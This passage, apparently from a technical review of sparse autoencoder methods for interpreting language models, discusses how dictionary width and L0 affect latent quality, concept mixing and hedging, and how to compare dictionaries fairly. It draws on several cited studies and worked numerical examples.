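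At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with an L0 of 1. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 n$. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits, still longer than the ordinary SAE's message. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the SAE loses some information and the two extremes lose none.

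The rule can also discourage latents for combinations of concepts, such as "red triangle". Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each concept, or three latents that never fire together: one for each concept alone and one for both. The table includes only the bits needed to specify which latents are on.

| Tokens with both concepts | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
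|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, but its description is shorter only when the concepts often occur together.

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable error, train SAEs of different widths and L0 values that meet it, round the activations as coarsely as the error allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had an intermediate width and L0, which the paper shows on a graph without stating the values. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments.

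They didn't select an SAE for a language model this way, but Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 suggests what would happen. It predicts about the same error for 131,072 latents with 128 active as for 2,097,152 latents with 32 active. At 7 bits per activation, the descriptions take 3,072 and 896 bits, so the rule would select the wider dictionary. At these sizes, doubling the width shortens the description if L0 falls by more than about 4%. Minimising description length rules out extremely wide dictionaries, but it may still select ones far larger than most researchers can afford to train.

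The rule also can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed width, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal errors, and changing L0 changes the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) makes this objection and proposes a different test.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of concepts present at once, and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it. Their smallest example has five perpendicular concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 is 2. One concept is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated to each other.

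An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts correctly. A second SAE started at this correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four all picked up some of it. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

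Training moves away from the correct solution because mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose concepts $i$ and $j$ are both present at strength 1, but only latent $i$ can fire. If it points exactly along concept $i$, it misses $j$ completely, for a squared error of 1. If its direction tilts slightly, to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$ scaled to length one, the errors are

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with } j \text{ present}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with } j \text{ absent}$$

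At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tilt reduces the error from 1 to 0.80 when $j$ is present and adds only 0.01 when $j$ is absent. This calculation ignores the decoder's constant offset, which can supply the average amount of a missing concept. The offset is probably why mixing in the trained SAEs depended on whether concepts were correlated, not just on whether they occurred together.

A larger example had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed concepts together. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

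The starting L0 also affected what the SAE learned. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right concepts, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully learned them.

### Detecting a wrong L0

In a real language model, nobody knows the true concepts, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same concept, their directions $w_i$ become more alike. The test averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

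$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

In the 50-concept example, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also performed best near that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimated that the correct L0 was about 200 to 250.

The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. The agreement with sparse probing may also have another cause, since a code with a lower L0 carries less information about the activations and could make probing worse even if latents didn't mix concepts. A single average L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix concepts less than at 200, and others more.

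The L0 estimate of 200 to 250 doesn't necessarily contradict SAEBench's range for the same layer, because SAEBench also counts explanation scores, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not measure. A latent that mixes in small amounts of several other concepts may still fire mainly on one theme and be easy to describe. Explanation scores could therefore keep rising even after L0 falls low enough for latents to start mixing concepts.

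The correct L0 also depends on width. For SAEs with only 25 latents trained on the 50-concept data, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because a narrower dictionary represents fewer concepts. An L0 that suits a narrow dictionary could therefore be too low for a wide one. In a sweep over widths at constant L0, this mismatch might explain some of the decline in how well wider SAEs separate concepts.

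### When a dictionary is too narrow

Too few latents can cause similar mixing even if L0 is right. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two concepts and a single-latent SAE. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned only the more common one. When the less common concept occurred only alongside the other, and did so in a fifth of cases, the latent also included it, at about a quarter of the other's strength.

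They call this hedging. A stronger L1 penalty prevented it when the two concepts had a weak positive correlation, but not when one occurred only with the other or when they tended not to occur together.

Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both the enlarged SAE and the original on the same 250 million additional tokens. If an old latent had been carrying part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and, for comparison, along 64 random directions.

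On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but it didn't disappear even at 65,536. L0 had only a minor effect between about 5 and 200. Some of the decline with width may come from how hedging is measured. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so the average existing latent in the wide dictionary is less likely to be related to a new one. Adding latents in proportion to width would help show how much of the decline is due to the measure.

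### Moving latents between dictionaries

If there were a correct width, a dictionary of that size would contain every concept, and none of its latents would be a combination of simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

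Their method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 small), count the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, link it to every similar latent in the smaller SAE, and swap each linked group for its counterpart.

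Adding novel latents reduced the reconstruction error on average, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding the other latents without a swap tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. By alternating additions and swaps, the researchers expanded the SAE from 768 latents to 12,288.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smaller SAE has no similar latent. Adding latents still helped at the end of the series, where the last doubling of width reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

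Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAEs' latents were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German and space, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

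The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and at least one large dictionary contained many latents that were not basic units. This is evidence against a single correct width, although the study covers only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

The evidence for combinations is weaker than the evidence for missing concepts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and a direction for Einstein could resemble one for scientists without the model using the scientist direction to build it. Matching by direction is also imperfect, because the latents for "the" and for possessives that Zhang and Wang found would pass the GPT-2 threshold but rarely fire together.

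If wider dictionaries keep revealing new concepts, the number of concepts counted on a token depends on the dictionary's width. There could then be a correct L0 for each width, but not one for the language model as a whole. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the best one for the task.

### Comparing two dictionaries fairly

A fair comparison starts with several SAEs at each width, trained on the same data over a range of L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a range of 20 to 200, because many measures depend strongly on L0. If the argument for a higher L0 is right, the range should extend to at least 300. Training some of the SAEs more than once would show how much scores vary by chance.

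The next step is to compare the dictionaries at equal L0, interpolating where no two SAEs match exactly. This shows which dictionary has more explainable latents when a reader must consider the same number per token. Reconstruction error alone shouldn't determine which dictionary is better, because mixed latents can lower it.

A comparison at equal prediction loss instead shows which dictionary is easier to explain when both preserve the model's behaviour equally well. The wider one usually needs fewer active latents to do this, so it also benefits from a lower L0. The losses should match closely. In the layer 6 pair that Braun and colleagues matched on loss, the sparser SAE still preserved the model's predictions slightly better, raising the loss by 0.125 compared with 0.145 for the other.

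At each of these points, scoring a partly frozen SAE of the same width and L0, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, helps show how much of the score depends on fully trained directions.

Finally, researchers should report scores separately for latents in different frequency bands. The hypothetical example below shows why. Both dictionaries have the same score in every band, but the wider one has more rare latents.

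| Firing frequency | Score in both | Share of narrow dictionary | Share of wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 0.85 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.75 | 60% | 38% |
| Above 0.1% | 0.60 | 10% | 2% |
| Average score | | 0.765 | 0.807 |

The wide dictionary's average score is 0.04 higher, even though its latents are no easier to explain at any given frequency. This difference is as large as the detection gain that Paulo and colleagues measured. Averaging the frequency bands with the same weights for both dictionaries removes it.

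This comparison needs enough latents in each frequency band. If scores within a band have a standard deviation of 0.15, sampling 400 latents per band from each dictionary gives the difference in mean score a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.03. Dense latents are rare, so researchers should sample each band separately.
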